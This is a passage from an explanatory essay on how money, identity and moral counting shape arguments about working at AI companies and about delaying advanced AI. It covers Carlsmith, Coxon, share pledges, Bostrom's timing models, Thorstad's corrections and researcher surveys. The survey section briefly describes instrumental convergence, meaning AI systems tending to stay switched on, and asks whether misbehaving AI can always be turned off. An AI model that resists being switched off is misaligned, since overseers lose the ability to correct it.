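The job does good if she brings AI forward by less than about an hour, and harm if she brings it forward by more. Whether someone else would otherwise have done the job mostly changes how much good or harm she does. If a company's 5,000 employees together bring AI forward by three months, the average is 26 minutes each. Someone who trains larger models might bring it forward by several hours, and someone who tests them for dangerous behaviour by almost nothing, but nobody can measure one person's effect to the nearest hour.

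An applicant who wants the job can easily misuse the idea that someone else would take it, by claiming that the replacement would do the same harm but less good. If the researcher applies the 90% discount only to the harm from speeding up AI, the job looks worthwhile as long as she brings AI forward by less than nine hours. The next hire might indeed be an equally good engineer who cares less about safety, but she would need evidence of that.

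The careers organisation 80,000 Hours is sceptical of the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. Its *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) points out that an offer is a reason to think you would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, so hiring one more person probably means more work gets done.

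The $1 million offsets little more than a minute of speed-up in the first column and 13 minutes in the second. Donations matter more when the donor is easy to replace, which is the original case for "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate the money. They also matter more when the donor expects them to do more good, so a donor who is optimistic enough about where the money will go can justify almost any job. At $31 a life, the figure from the invented calculation for the OpenAI grant, $1 million is worth 32,000 lives and outweighs everything else in the table.

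The table also compares the job only with doing nothing. If the researcher could save 5,000 lives in expectation at a non-profit without speeding up AI, she should work there in either case.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, published in November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained why he was changing jobs. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying how dangerous advanced AI might be. At Anthropic he would help write the description of how its Claude models should behave. He wasn't confident this was the best way for him to help, but thought it plausible enough to try.

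He thought the technology Anthropic and its rivals were building had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company had an adequate plan for making it safe. In his view, the medical and economic benefits didn't justify the risk, and the only viable defence of building superintelligence was that somebody else might build it anyway. He then went through the objections to taking the job.

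| Objection | Carlsmith's answer |
|---|---|
| The main danger is AI that disobeys its instructions, so better instructions won't help much | He gives this some weight, but thinks AI that follows flawed instructions is dangerous too, and that his background suits the work |
| Anthropic does more harm than good | He thinks it does more good, though he is less sure than he would like, and his own job could be worthwhile either way |
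| People outside the companies are better placed to slow AI down | Companies can help by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation, and the world also needs safety research |
| Anthropic already employs too many safety-minded people | He accepts that this is a real cost and is joining anyway |
| The job will restrict what he says in public | Anthropic must approve only what he writes about his work there, and he will have a strong reason to leave if he can't write as he wants |

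One reader said the essay seemed to make a full case for not working at Anthropic, and accused Carlsmith of straining to justify taking the job. Another replied that Carlsmith simply judged the strength of the objections differently. The first reader then suggested that Carlsmith could campaign for an international treaty on AI as a lobbyist or diplomat, an option the essay hadn't considered.

That criticism is partly justified. Carlsmith wrote that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more good elsewhere, and he chose not to explain his thinking on that. Readers can therefore check his answers to the general objections, but not how he compared the job with his alternatives, which is the comparison most likely to reverse his decision.

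His pessimism is only weak evidence that he reasoned fairly, because higher estimates of risk weaken neither the case for his job nor Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier. Two other admissions could have done more to weaken his case for the job. He was wary of arguments that rely on Anthropic doing good at a crippling cost to its business. He also warned that imagining the world without Anthropic can be misleading, because its staff would be doing something else.

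Carlsmith dealt openly with his own incentives. He had published his main views before joining Anthropic, which gives outsiders a dated record to compare with what he says later. He planned to keep talking to people with other views, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the company's shares lose value. He admitted that some risk of bias would remain.

A reader asked why he would accept shares at all, since he might then lose a lot of money by concluding that a model was unsafe. He replied that he would take them for now and might give them up later. He mentioned donations, but also his own freedom, helping his family and perhaps having children. Someone rationalizing would probably have mentioned only the donations. But describing the conflict of interest honestly doesn't remove it.

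Another Anthropic employee said that the value of their shares had hardly affected their decisions, and that they weren't sure they had ever thought about it when arguing for something commercially costly. They may be right, but Kunda describes motivated reasoners as also feeling that they are objective.

### Coxon's reasons for leaving

Jacob Coxon started from similar premises but resigned in September 2026, after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, but he was still working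 there.

Coxon left and Hubinger stayed, perhaps because their jobs differed, and both could be right. If Coxon's research made models more capable, it probably sped AI up more than Hubinger's alignment work did, and in the table an extra hour of speedup is enough to change the sign.

Leaving cost Coxon money. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months, and that employees can't keep any of their shares until they have stayed for six. He gave up his shares about ten weeks before the company went public. This is good evidence that money didn't motivate his argument, although the value of the shares isn't public. He still owns OpenAI shares, which could rise in value if his criticism hurt Anthropic. But he also criticised OpenAI, and a slowdown across the industry would probably make those shares less valuable.

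His post also had more than 115 million views within days, and someone who wants to be heard may value an audience that large more than shares. He could hardly have counted on it, though. Gizmodo was astonished by the reaction, because he had revealed no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, so his warning was mostly a prediction. But he also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. If he is right, employees overestimate how badly others would behave, which makes their own work look more valuable. This is one person's impression after four months. One way to test it would be to have employees write down what they expect rivals to do, then compare that with what the rivals do.

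80,000 Hours says that some jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk may be among the best available, but that most jobs at frontier AI companies mainly speed up AI. It recommends avoiding those unless you trust the company's leadership enough to "feel awesome" about it being a force for good. It also warns that high pay can keep people in a job after they think they should leave, and that colleagues who praise the company are a selected group. Its suggestions include keeping savings and having friends whose incomes don't depend on the company's success.

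80,000 Hours last substantially updated that advice in August 2024. Its September 2026 page, *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, lists both AI safety advocacy and earning to give among its career paths. The organisation is also tied to the industry through Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder and whose wife, it discloses, owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. But someone who only wanted to please Anthropic probably wouldn't advise people against most of the jobs there.

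### Giving away Anthropic shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and later fell to nearer $1 trillion. Amodei had said in January that each founder had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions.

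Such pledges reduce a conflict of interest without ending it. Suppose a founder has $10 billion in shares and has pledged $8 billion of them to charity. A safety decision that halved the share price would cost the founder $1 billion personally, compared with $5 billion without the pledge, and would cost the charities $4 billion. At $5,000 per life saved, that $4 billion could save 800,000 lives, so even a founder who cares nothing for money now has an apparently unselfish reason to protect the share price.

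That reason should carry little weight in a decision about existential risk. Saving 800,000 lives is equivalent to cutting existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, so the decision would still be right if it cut risk by more than that. But the reduction in risk has to be guessed, unlike the $4 billion, and somebody who would rather not lose the money can easily guess that it is less than 0.01 points.

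Anthropic matches some employees' donations. According to one employee, it gives three dollars for every dollar of shares that relatively early staff donate, on up to half of their shares. An early employee with $10 million in shares could direct $20 million to charity by giving away $5 million. The match quadruples the donations term and makes the charities more dependent on the company's success.

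In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) argues that utilitarians can often convince themselves that what benefits them also benefits everyone. She repeats critics' complaint that effective altruists have justified mansions and luxury restaurants as ways to attract rich donors. Such justifications show how flexible the reasoning is, but not that any particular donor at Anthropic is insincere. Stock acknowledges that most of the staff there seem sincere, or are at least pretending to be.

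She also describes a former employee who remembers being asked at a job interview whether he would commit two-thirds of his shares to charity. He wasn't sure whether the job depended on his answer. He said yes, then resigned before he received any shares. A candidate gives up nothing by saying yes, so the answer is weak evidence. Actually giving the shares away would be much better evidence.

### Whether the movement can still oppose the industry

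On the day of the listing, Connor Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists had become too entangled with AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future. Williams wanted humanists to take the lead instead.

A foundation that holds $10 billion in Anthropic shares might consider a $10 million grant to a campaign for stricter AI laws. If the campaign would lower the share price by 1%, the foundation would lose $100 million on its shares, so the grant would really cost it $110 million. Its staff could think such campaigns were poor value without being greedy, because the $100 million would have gone to charity.

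The foundation could avoid this by selling its shares and buying a broad range of other investments. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the listing gives donors a way to make their wealth less dependent on Anthropic once they are free to sell. Those who still keep most of their wealth in Anthropic after that will need to explain why. They might expect the shares to rise, but then their plans for doing good depend on the company's success.

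In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis argues that AI safety funding mainly spreads money around a small community, and that the problem isn't neglected when Anthropic is worth more than a trillion dollars. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made about $840 million in grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health.

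The first argument raises a fair question, but specialists receive most of the money in any small field. Critics would need to show that outsiders with equally good proposals do worse. These totals also don't show whether the grants help AI companies or restrain them. The second argument confuses spending on AI with spending on safety. AI can attract billions of dollars while safety work remains underfunded.

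There is evidence that parts of the movement and its allies do oppose the companies. More than 100 people, including Coxon, protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing. Nolan quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre.

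The Trump administration has attacked effective altruism from the other side, for promoting AI "doom" (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). An attack from an administration that wants fast AI development suggests that the movement has some power to oppose it, though politicians sometimes exaggerate an enemy's power. Both criticisms may be partly right about different people, since those who protest outside Anthropic don't usually own its shares.

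### Bankman-Fried and FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried is the best-known person to have earned a fortune in order to give it away. Émile Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, a hostile account of effective altruism, describes Bankman-Fried's lunch in 2012 with William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders. Bankman-Fried was then a student, so he can't have taken up earning to give as an excuse for a fortune he already had. He later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022 after billions of dollars of its customers' money had gone to his trading firm, Alameda. A jury convicted him of fraud the following year.

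Bankman-Fried had openly defended taking very large risks. A second billion dollars adds little to one person's comfort, but it can buy almost as many malaria nets as the first, so a donor has less reason than other people to avoid risk. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried had some doubts about the set-up but said he would play it repeatedly. After ten rounds, the expected value has risen by 22%, but the chance that anything is left is about 1 in 840.

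Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Sam Bankman-Fried thought rules against lying and stealing didn't fit with his utilitarianism. Her testimony suggests that utilitarian reasoning drove his conduct, but she had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors, so she had a reason to emphasise his influence. After FTX collapsed, he agreed with a reporter's suggestion that his talk of ethics had been mostly a front, then said that wasn't all of it. His answer suggests the reasoning was an excuse, although he gave it just after his reputation had been destroyed. At his trial he admitted mistakes but denied defrauding anyone.

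His attitude to risk explains the size of his bets better than it explains the fraud. His willingness to lose his own fortune didn't justify gambling with his customers' savings. An honest expected-value argument for using their deposits would have had to include their losses, the chance of being caught and the damage to every cause he supported. Such an argument, written before he used the money, would be strong evidence that the reasoning came first. Neither the interview nor Ellison's account of his views on lying and stealing contains one.

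## Counting lives for and against faster AI

People who want AI sooner and people who want it later can use the same formula and agree about the risks, yet reach opposite conclusions because they count different lives. *Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), begins by arguing for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³, so more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling it. For anyone who thinks those lives matter as much as ours, speeding up technology by one second seems to do more good than almost any charity.

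Bostrom then argued that the same people should care far more about safety than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future would last a billion equally good years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of its value, while an added percentage point of existential risk would lose a hundredth in expectation. It would therefore be worth waiting up to ten million years to cut the risk by one point.

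### Counting only people alive today

Nobody now alive would benefit from waiting that long. On a person-affecting view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but people who are never born lose nothing. Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that someone with this view has more reason to hurry, since people alive today will benefit only if the technology arrives before they die.

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would end almost all of those deaths, a year's delay costs 62 million lives, and extinction costs 8.2 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than

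62 million ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.76 percentage points.

| Whose lives count | What AI would do for people now alive | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who might live in the next billion years | Makes almost no difference to the sum | 0.0000001 points |
| People now alive | End nearly all deaths | 0.76 points |
| People now alive | End half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
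| People now alive | Give ten more years to each person | 0.15 points |

The last row is in years of life instead of deaths. If AI is delayed by a year, 62 million people lose ten years each, or 620 million years in total. In an extinction, 8.2 billion people each lose the roughly 40 years they would have had anyway plus the ten that AI would have added, or 410 billion years in total.

The break-even value varies by a factor of five with the medical assumptions and by a factor of millions with the choice of whose lives count. If a year's delay would cut the risk by 0.1 points, waiting comes out far ahead in the first row and behind in the others. If it would cut the risk by 1 point, as in the earlier calculations about OpenAI and Anthropic, waiting comes out ahead in every row, though only narrowly in the second, by 82 million lives to 62 million.

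Either way of counting can be sincere, but counting future lives only when they help the argument is a warning sign. An executive might tell patients that each year's delay will mean 62 million more deaths, then tell workers who have lost their jobs to AI that their losses are trivial compared with the trillions of people to come. A campaigner for a pause might dismiss the 62 million deaths as trivial by the same comparison, then oppose creating vast numbers of happy digital minds because nobody is harmed by never existing.

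An author can have honest reasons to use both counts. They may be unsure which is right and give some weight to each, but then the weights should stay the same from one argument to the next. They can also run the calculation with each count to check whether the conclusion holds either way.

### The case for speed

Matthew Barnett is a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up that works on automating jobs with AI. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he argues that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, so decisions about AI should rest on what it will do for people alive today. He would accept a one-year delay that cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. Both answers fit the second row of the table, where a ten-year delay breaks even if it cuts extinction risk by 7.6 points.

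Barnett says nearly a billion people who might otherwise have lived would die in that decade. At 62 million deaths a year, the total would be closer to 620 million. The error favours his conclusion but doesn't change it, because his figure would put the break-even value at about 12 points and he compares it with one point.

Barnett also argues that AI which destroyed humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own, so the universe wouldn't stay empty. Human extinction would then be a disaster for eight billion people, but not the astronomical loss that Bostrom described. Some critics reply that the AI might not be conscious, in which case its civilisation would be worthless. Barnett sees no reason why only biological brains should matter morally.

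Even if Barnett is right about consciousness, this argument works only if the AI civilisation would be almost exactly as good as ours. If it were 99.9% as good, extinction would still lose a thousandth of the value of the billion-year future, and reducing the risk by one percentage point would still justify 10,000 years of delay. Barnett needs to claim that the AI civilisation is as likely to be better than ours as worse, or rely on his first argument, that such distant effects are unpredictable.

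Barnett also disagrees with advocates of delay about the facts. He thinks extinction is very unlikely and that delay would do little to prevent it, because planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer through use rather than waiting. A commenter asked how going faster would help, since people adapt more easily to gradual change. Barnett's examples support releasing AI and learning from it more clearly than they support speeding it up. Earlier, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warning of extinction offered little evidence.

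Jaime Sevilla, who directs the research organisation Epoch AI, has written that on balance he supports faster AI development. He put the chance that AI turns out badly for humans at 15%, and worried more about concentrated power than about a violent takeover. He also said he "selfishly" wanted his parents, his friends and himself to benefit, and that he wouldn't endanger the current generation for a small reduction in the long-term risk. Critics objected that his view gives almost no value to people who aren't yet born. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind defended him, saying people can care about the future without letting it outweigh everyone alive today.

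Sevilla's position is consistent if he counts mainly living people, because a ten-year delay would then need to cut the risk by several percentage points to be worthwhile. He also gave an unflattering reason when he could have talked only about curing diseases. That makes rationalization less likely, though it doesn't show that his estimates are right.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, worked through the person-affecting sum in more detail. Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and that with it they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises life expectancy as long as

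(1 − chance that everyone dies) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

A critic pointed out that the same calculation would justify killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that he was describing life expectancy, not saying that such a risk was acceptable, and that his later models allow for people who value each extra year less as their lives get longer.

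Those later models also allow for waiting while researchers make AI safer. In the simplest,

best wait in years = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ is the annual death rate before AI, and m₁ is the death rate afterwards. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months.

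That short wait depends heavily on m₀. Bostrom sets it at 2.5% because a constant death rate at that level gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But 62 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people is 0.76%, since most people are young enough to survive the next few years. With 0.76%, the same formula gives a wait of about 11 years. The wait should be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but still years rather than months.

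Bostrom's constant death rate is an ordinary simplification, and nothing suggests that he chose it for its effect, but it favours speed far more than his openly cautious assumption favours delay. He calls a life expectancy of 1,400 years after the launch conservative, but if people lived forever, the best wait would shorten by only about three months. A reader who checked only that assumption would miss the one with the larger effect.

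The appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives another example in which the recommendation is sensitive to the assumptions. If the risk starts at 50% and falls each year by 1% of its current level, and people discount future years by 3%, the best wait is 29 years. If life after AI is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is to launch immediately. Bostrom also accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait, but one reader complained that he never estimated how likely these were.

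In the online discussion, a critic argued that the choice of ethical framework had determined the answer before any modelling began, and that, under the same framework, earlier generations should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. The second objection has some force. A society that accepted a new 0.76% risk of extinction every year would have a 50% chance of destroying itself within about 91 years. But it wouldn't need to keep taking that risk if a single launch ended most deaths.

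Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and was studying one part of a more complicated position. Since he had described the view's implications in 2003, his later paper isn't evidence that he changed how he counts lives to suit a new conclusion. He tentatively advises reaching human-level AI quickly, then perhaps pausing briefly before using it fully. He lists many ways pauses could backfire, including the overhang that worried OpenAI.

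In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent". Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any policy. But his summary of the advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is easier to remember than that qualification.

### The case for putting AI risk first

The case for reducing AI's existential risk is strong even without counting future generations. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are willing to spend to save a life. At that price, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output. Spread over twenty years, that would justify spending about 5% of output a year if the spending eliminated the risk, or 0.5%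 if it reduced the risk by a tenth. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the pandemic to address a risk of death of about 0.3%.

Funding safety research doesn't have to delay AI, so someone who wants faster AI for the sake of living people can also accept Jones's sum. Justifying very long delays, or putting AI risk ahead of every other cause, usually requires counting future lives, which gives much larger numbers.

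David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that future lives count fully, but disputes how many there will be. Bostrom argued in 2013 that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over the next billion years, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that humanity would have to survive ten million centuries for all those lives to exist. Even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long would require a risk below about two in a million per century. Many longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, put this century's risk at 15% to 20%.

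Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. Humanity can then expect to survive only

0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4 more centuries.

Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% raises the total from 4 centuries to 4.05, a gain of five years. If a year's delay removes one year from that future, a one-point cut in risk justifies up to five years of delay, not ten million, and a one-year delay must cut risk by 0.2 points to make up for the lost year. Someone who counts every future life would then give much the same advice as someone who counts only the living.

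Thorstad similarly corrects a published estimate of the cost of reducing biological risks. In one version of the estimate, the cost was $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the risk of extinction from all causes is 20% per century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If today's spending also reduces the danger only in this century, it rises again, to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Thorstad adds that forecasts of enormous future populations leave out the chance that the population will shrink.

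The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) rejects this conclusion in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. His main reply is that the risk might fall almost to zero after a dangerous period, and that even a small chance of this restores most of the value. On the simple billion-year sum, a one-in-a-thousand chance makes cutting the risk by one percentage point worth 10,000 years of delay. Thorstad's paper mostly sets this possibility aside, so his corrections are decisive only for people who are nearly certain that the risk will stay high.

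But an advocate who cites a 20% risk to show that the problem is urgent, and a billion-year future to show that it is important, needs to explain why the risk will fall so far. One coherent explanation is that a well-behaved superintelligence would protect humanity from everything else, but that is also a reason not to wait too long for one.

### Money, identity and hostility

Barnett's company, Mechanize, gives him an obvious financial interest in faster AI. One critic on an effective altruism forum said it was fair to accuse firms like Mechanize, along with tobacco companies, of motivated reasoning. Another reader said Barnett would probably become a billionaire if the company succeeded. Barnett agreed that he stood to profit much more from his views than Yudkowsky did from his, but said he had formed them before he could profit from them.

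*Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a discussion thread that Barnett opened in 2020, provides some support for this. In April 2024, about a year before Mechanize launched, he listed ideas that made him more optimistic about AI and less likely to support heavy regulation. But someone can oppose heavy regulation without wanting acceleration. A reader of his older comments thought that his forecast had changed little, but that he had become more positive about it.

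Another commenter turned the accusation on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The commenter said that it pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that both would probably lose their jobs if they decided the risk of extinction was very low.

The size of a salary matters less than how much of it a person would lose by changing their mind. Soares used to be a software engineer at Google and Microsoft, and defenders said he could earn more by going back. Yudkowsky replied that he had once been given cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He also said he had publicly changed the institute's mission twice. In 2001 he told its main funder, who had been paying for rapid progress on AI, that making AI safe might be a problem. In the early 2020s he announced that safety research probably wouldn't finish in time.

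Telling a funder something unwelcome is good evidence of independence. But both changes made Yudkowsky more worried about AI, so they don't show what would happen if he became less worried. The commenter who had brought up the salaries agreed that money probably had little influence on Yudkowsky, and suggested that the attraction of an all-embracing worldview often matters more. Barnett also thought people's social groups influence them more than money does.

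Age could be another conflict of interest. In Bostrom's model, old or ill people should want superintelligence sooner, because they are less likely to survive a delay. Healthy 25-year-olds who call for a ten-year pause are asking others to take most of the risk of waiting. Neither group usually mentions this.

A critic who is hostile to effective altruism can still be right. Some critics are openly hostile, and defenders of the movement sometimes blame criticism on hostility. Thorstad wrote his paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a centre of longtermist research, and anyone can check his calculations. Even Bentham's Bulldog calls his objections "consistently thoughtful and interesting".

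Critics also accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products or to get laws that keep out competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Scott Alexander (2026) replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried, and that company leaders were worried before they had companies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on AI, began campaigning about the danger in 2023. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

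For company leaders, Alexander relies on records with known dates. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Dario Amodei didn't work in the technology industry but was discussing the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky. In a 2017 interview, Amodei was already worried that companies racing each other would neglect safety.

This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent the danger to sell Claude. It doesn't show that he was right, or that he would have supported building AI at the frontier without a stake in a company that does it. Alexander's examples of worried outsiders also need care, because Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and several of the others came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Their resignations make a sales motive unlikely, but they learned much of what they believe among people who already took the risk seriously.

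### What AI researchers say

Surveys reach people who haven't made a career of arguing about AI risk. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research.

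In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked a smaller group about their reasons. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 responded. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably hold both views.

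| Average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AI that behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

People in industry were slightly less worried than academics, which fits Alexander's claim better than the theory that companies are behind the alarm. But only 18 people from industry answered, and Field didn't restrict that group to frontier AI companies. Most of the ten or so safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that Field belonged to, but they are too few to explain the headline figure. Even if all ten agreed that researchers should be concerned, about 75% of the others must have agreed too.

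The 979 people who didn't answer are a bigger problem. If people concerned about catastrophe were three times as likely as others to reply to an email about AI safety, a true figure of 53% would produce the 77% that Field found. The larger survey is less affected by chance, but a large sample can be just as unrepresentative if the people who reply differ from those who don't. AI researchers are also self-selected. Those who think AI will never amount to much tend to work on something else, and those who find it too dangerous may leave.

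Field found that the least worried people knew the least about safety research. About 63% of his sample had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had heard of it but knew no more. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. He suggests that explaining such ideas would help. Learning about them may well make people more worried, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about them. Safety researchers knew slightly less than the others about some standard machine-learning methods.

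Even a perfectly representative estimate of extinction risk wouldn't settle whether to delay AI, because the break-even calculation depends on how much a delay would change that risk. Suppose two researchers both put the risk at 10% and count only people now alive. A year's delay is worthwhile if it would cut the risk by 1 percentage point, as one of them expects, but not if it would cut the risk by only half a point, as the other expects. Forecasting collaborations between sceptics and advocates could ask participants directly how much they think a delay would change the risk.

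## Pre-registration and adversarial review

In pre-registration, an analyst records the method, predictions and decision rule before anyone knows the result. Readers can then see what changed afterwards, which makes it harder for the analyst to hide that they stopped correcting a calculation once it supported the choice they preferred. In adversarial review, people with a reason to find fault examine the analysis. Scientists and charity funders have tried both, and some have measured the results.

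### Registered trials and registered reports

American researchers who run large drug trials now name their main outcome in a public registry before they have results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of them registered in advance, found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, all of them registered.

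Registration could have this effect because a trial measures many outcomes. A useless drug tested on twenty independent measures has a 40% chance of showing a significant benefit on at least one, and researchers who choose their main outcome afterwards can pick that one. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure they hadn't named as the main one. If those researchers had been free to choose, about half of the later trials might have counted as successes, which is close to the earlier rate of 57%.

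Other things changed around 2000 too. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute became directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials. In Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the earlier trials but only four of the later ones judged a treatment by signs such as blood pressure or narrowed arteries, which are usually easier to change than deaths or heart attacks. This difference in outcomes can't be the whole explanation, because among trials that measured deaths and illness directly, successes also fell, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop, but the twelve trials that could have reported a different success are the best reason to think it contributed.

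Psychologists have gone further with registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish it before the results exist. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) checked whether the results supported the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. They did in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. The 96% is too high to be a full record of what psychologists found, because even if every hypothesis were true, studies with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect would support only about 80% of them. But some of the gap may arise because researchers who doubt a famous finding have good reason to test it in a format that guarantees publication.

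Registering a plan without that guarantee may do much less. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies that had earned a prize or badge for pre-registration with similar studies that hadn't pre-registered. The two groups had similar shares of positive results and similar effect sizes. The pre-registered studies also had larger samples, which detect more real effects and could have masked a drop in false positives. Still, the contrast with registered reports suggests that it matters whether someone else agrees in advance to accept the result. For a foundation, that would mean having the board approve the decision rule before the estimates come in.

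### A one-page registration for a grant

Suppose a foundation has $4 million to spend, and a programme officer wants to spend it on a team that would test one AI company's models before release. The tests might lead the company to fix or delay a dangerous model, but a clean result might also help it release a model sooner. The form below measures everything in thousandths of a percentage point of existential risk, each equivalent to 80,000 lives in expectation.

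| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options | A: pay the testing team. B: give the money to university researchers, whose work has an estimated value of 0.6. C: buy malaria nets, saving 800 lives at $5,000 each, which equals 0.01 |
| Moral weights | Everyone now alive counts equally. The total that decides the grant leaves out people not yet born, and a second total includes them for information |
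| Decision rule | Two people with no ties to any option estimate A's four inputs separately, without seeing a total. The foundation averages their figures and funds the option with the highest total |
| Prediction 1 | By 30 June 2027, the team will have tested an unreleased model for at least four weeks (80%) |
| Prediction 2 | By 31 December 2028, the company will have changed or delayed a release and credited the tests (20%) |
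| Prediction 3 | By 31 December 2028, the company will have released a model early, citing a clean result (30%) |
| Scoring | Somebody outside the grants team scores the predictions |
| Changes | The officer can change the form, with reasons, until the estimates arrive. After that only the board can, and it must keep both versions on file |

The officer fills in the inputs for option A before asking the outsiders.

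| Input for option A | Officer's estimate | Plausible range | Break-even value against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the company changes or delays a release | 20% | 5% to 35% | 15% |
| Cut in risk if it does | 10 | 3 to 20 | 7.5 |
| Chance that a clean result speeds up a release | 30% | 15% to 50% | 47% |
| Rise in risk if it does | 3 | 1 to 8 | 4.7 |

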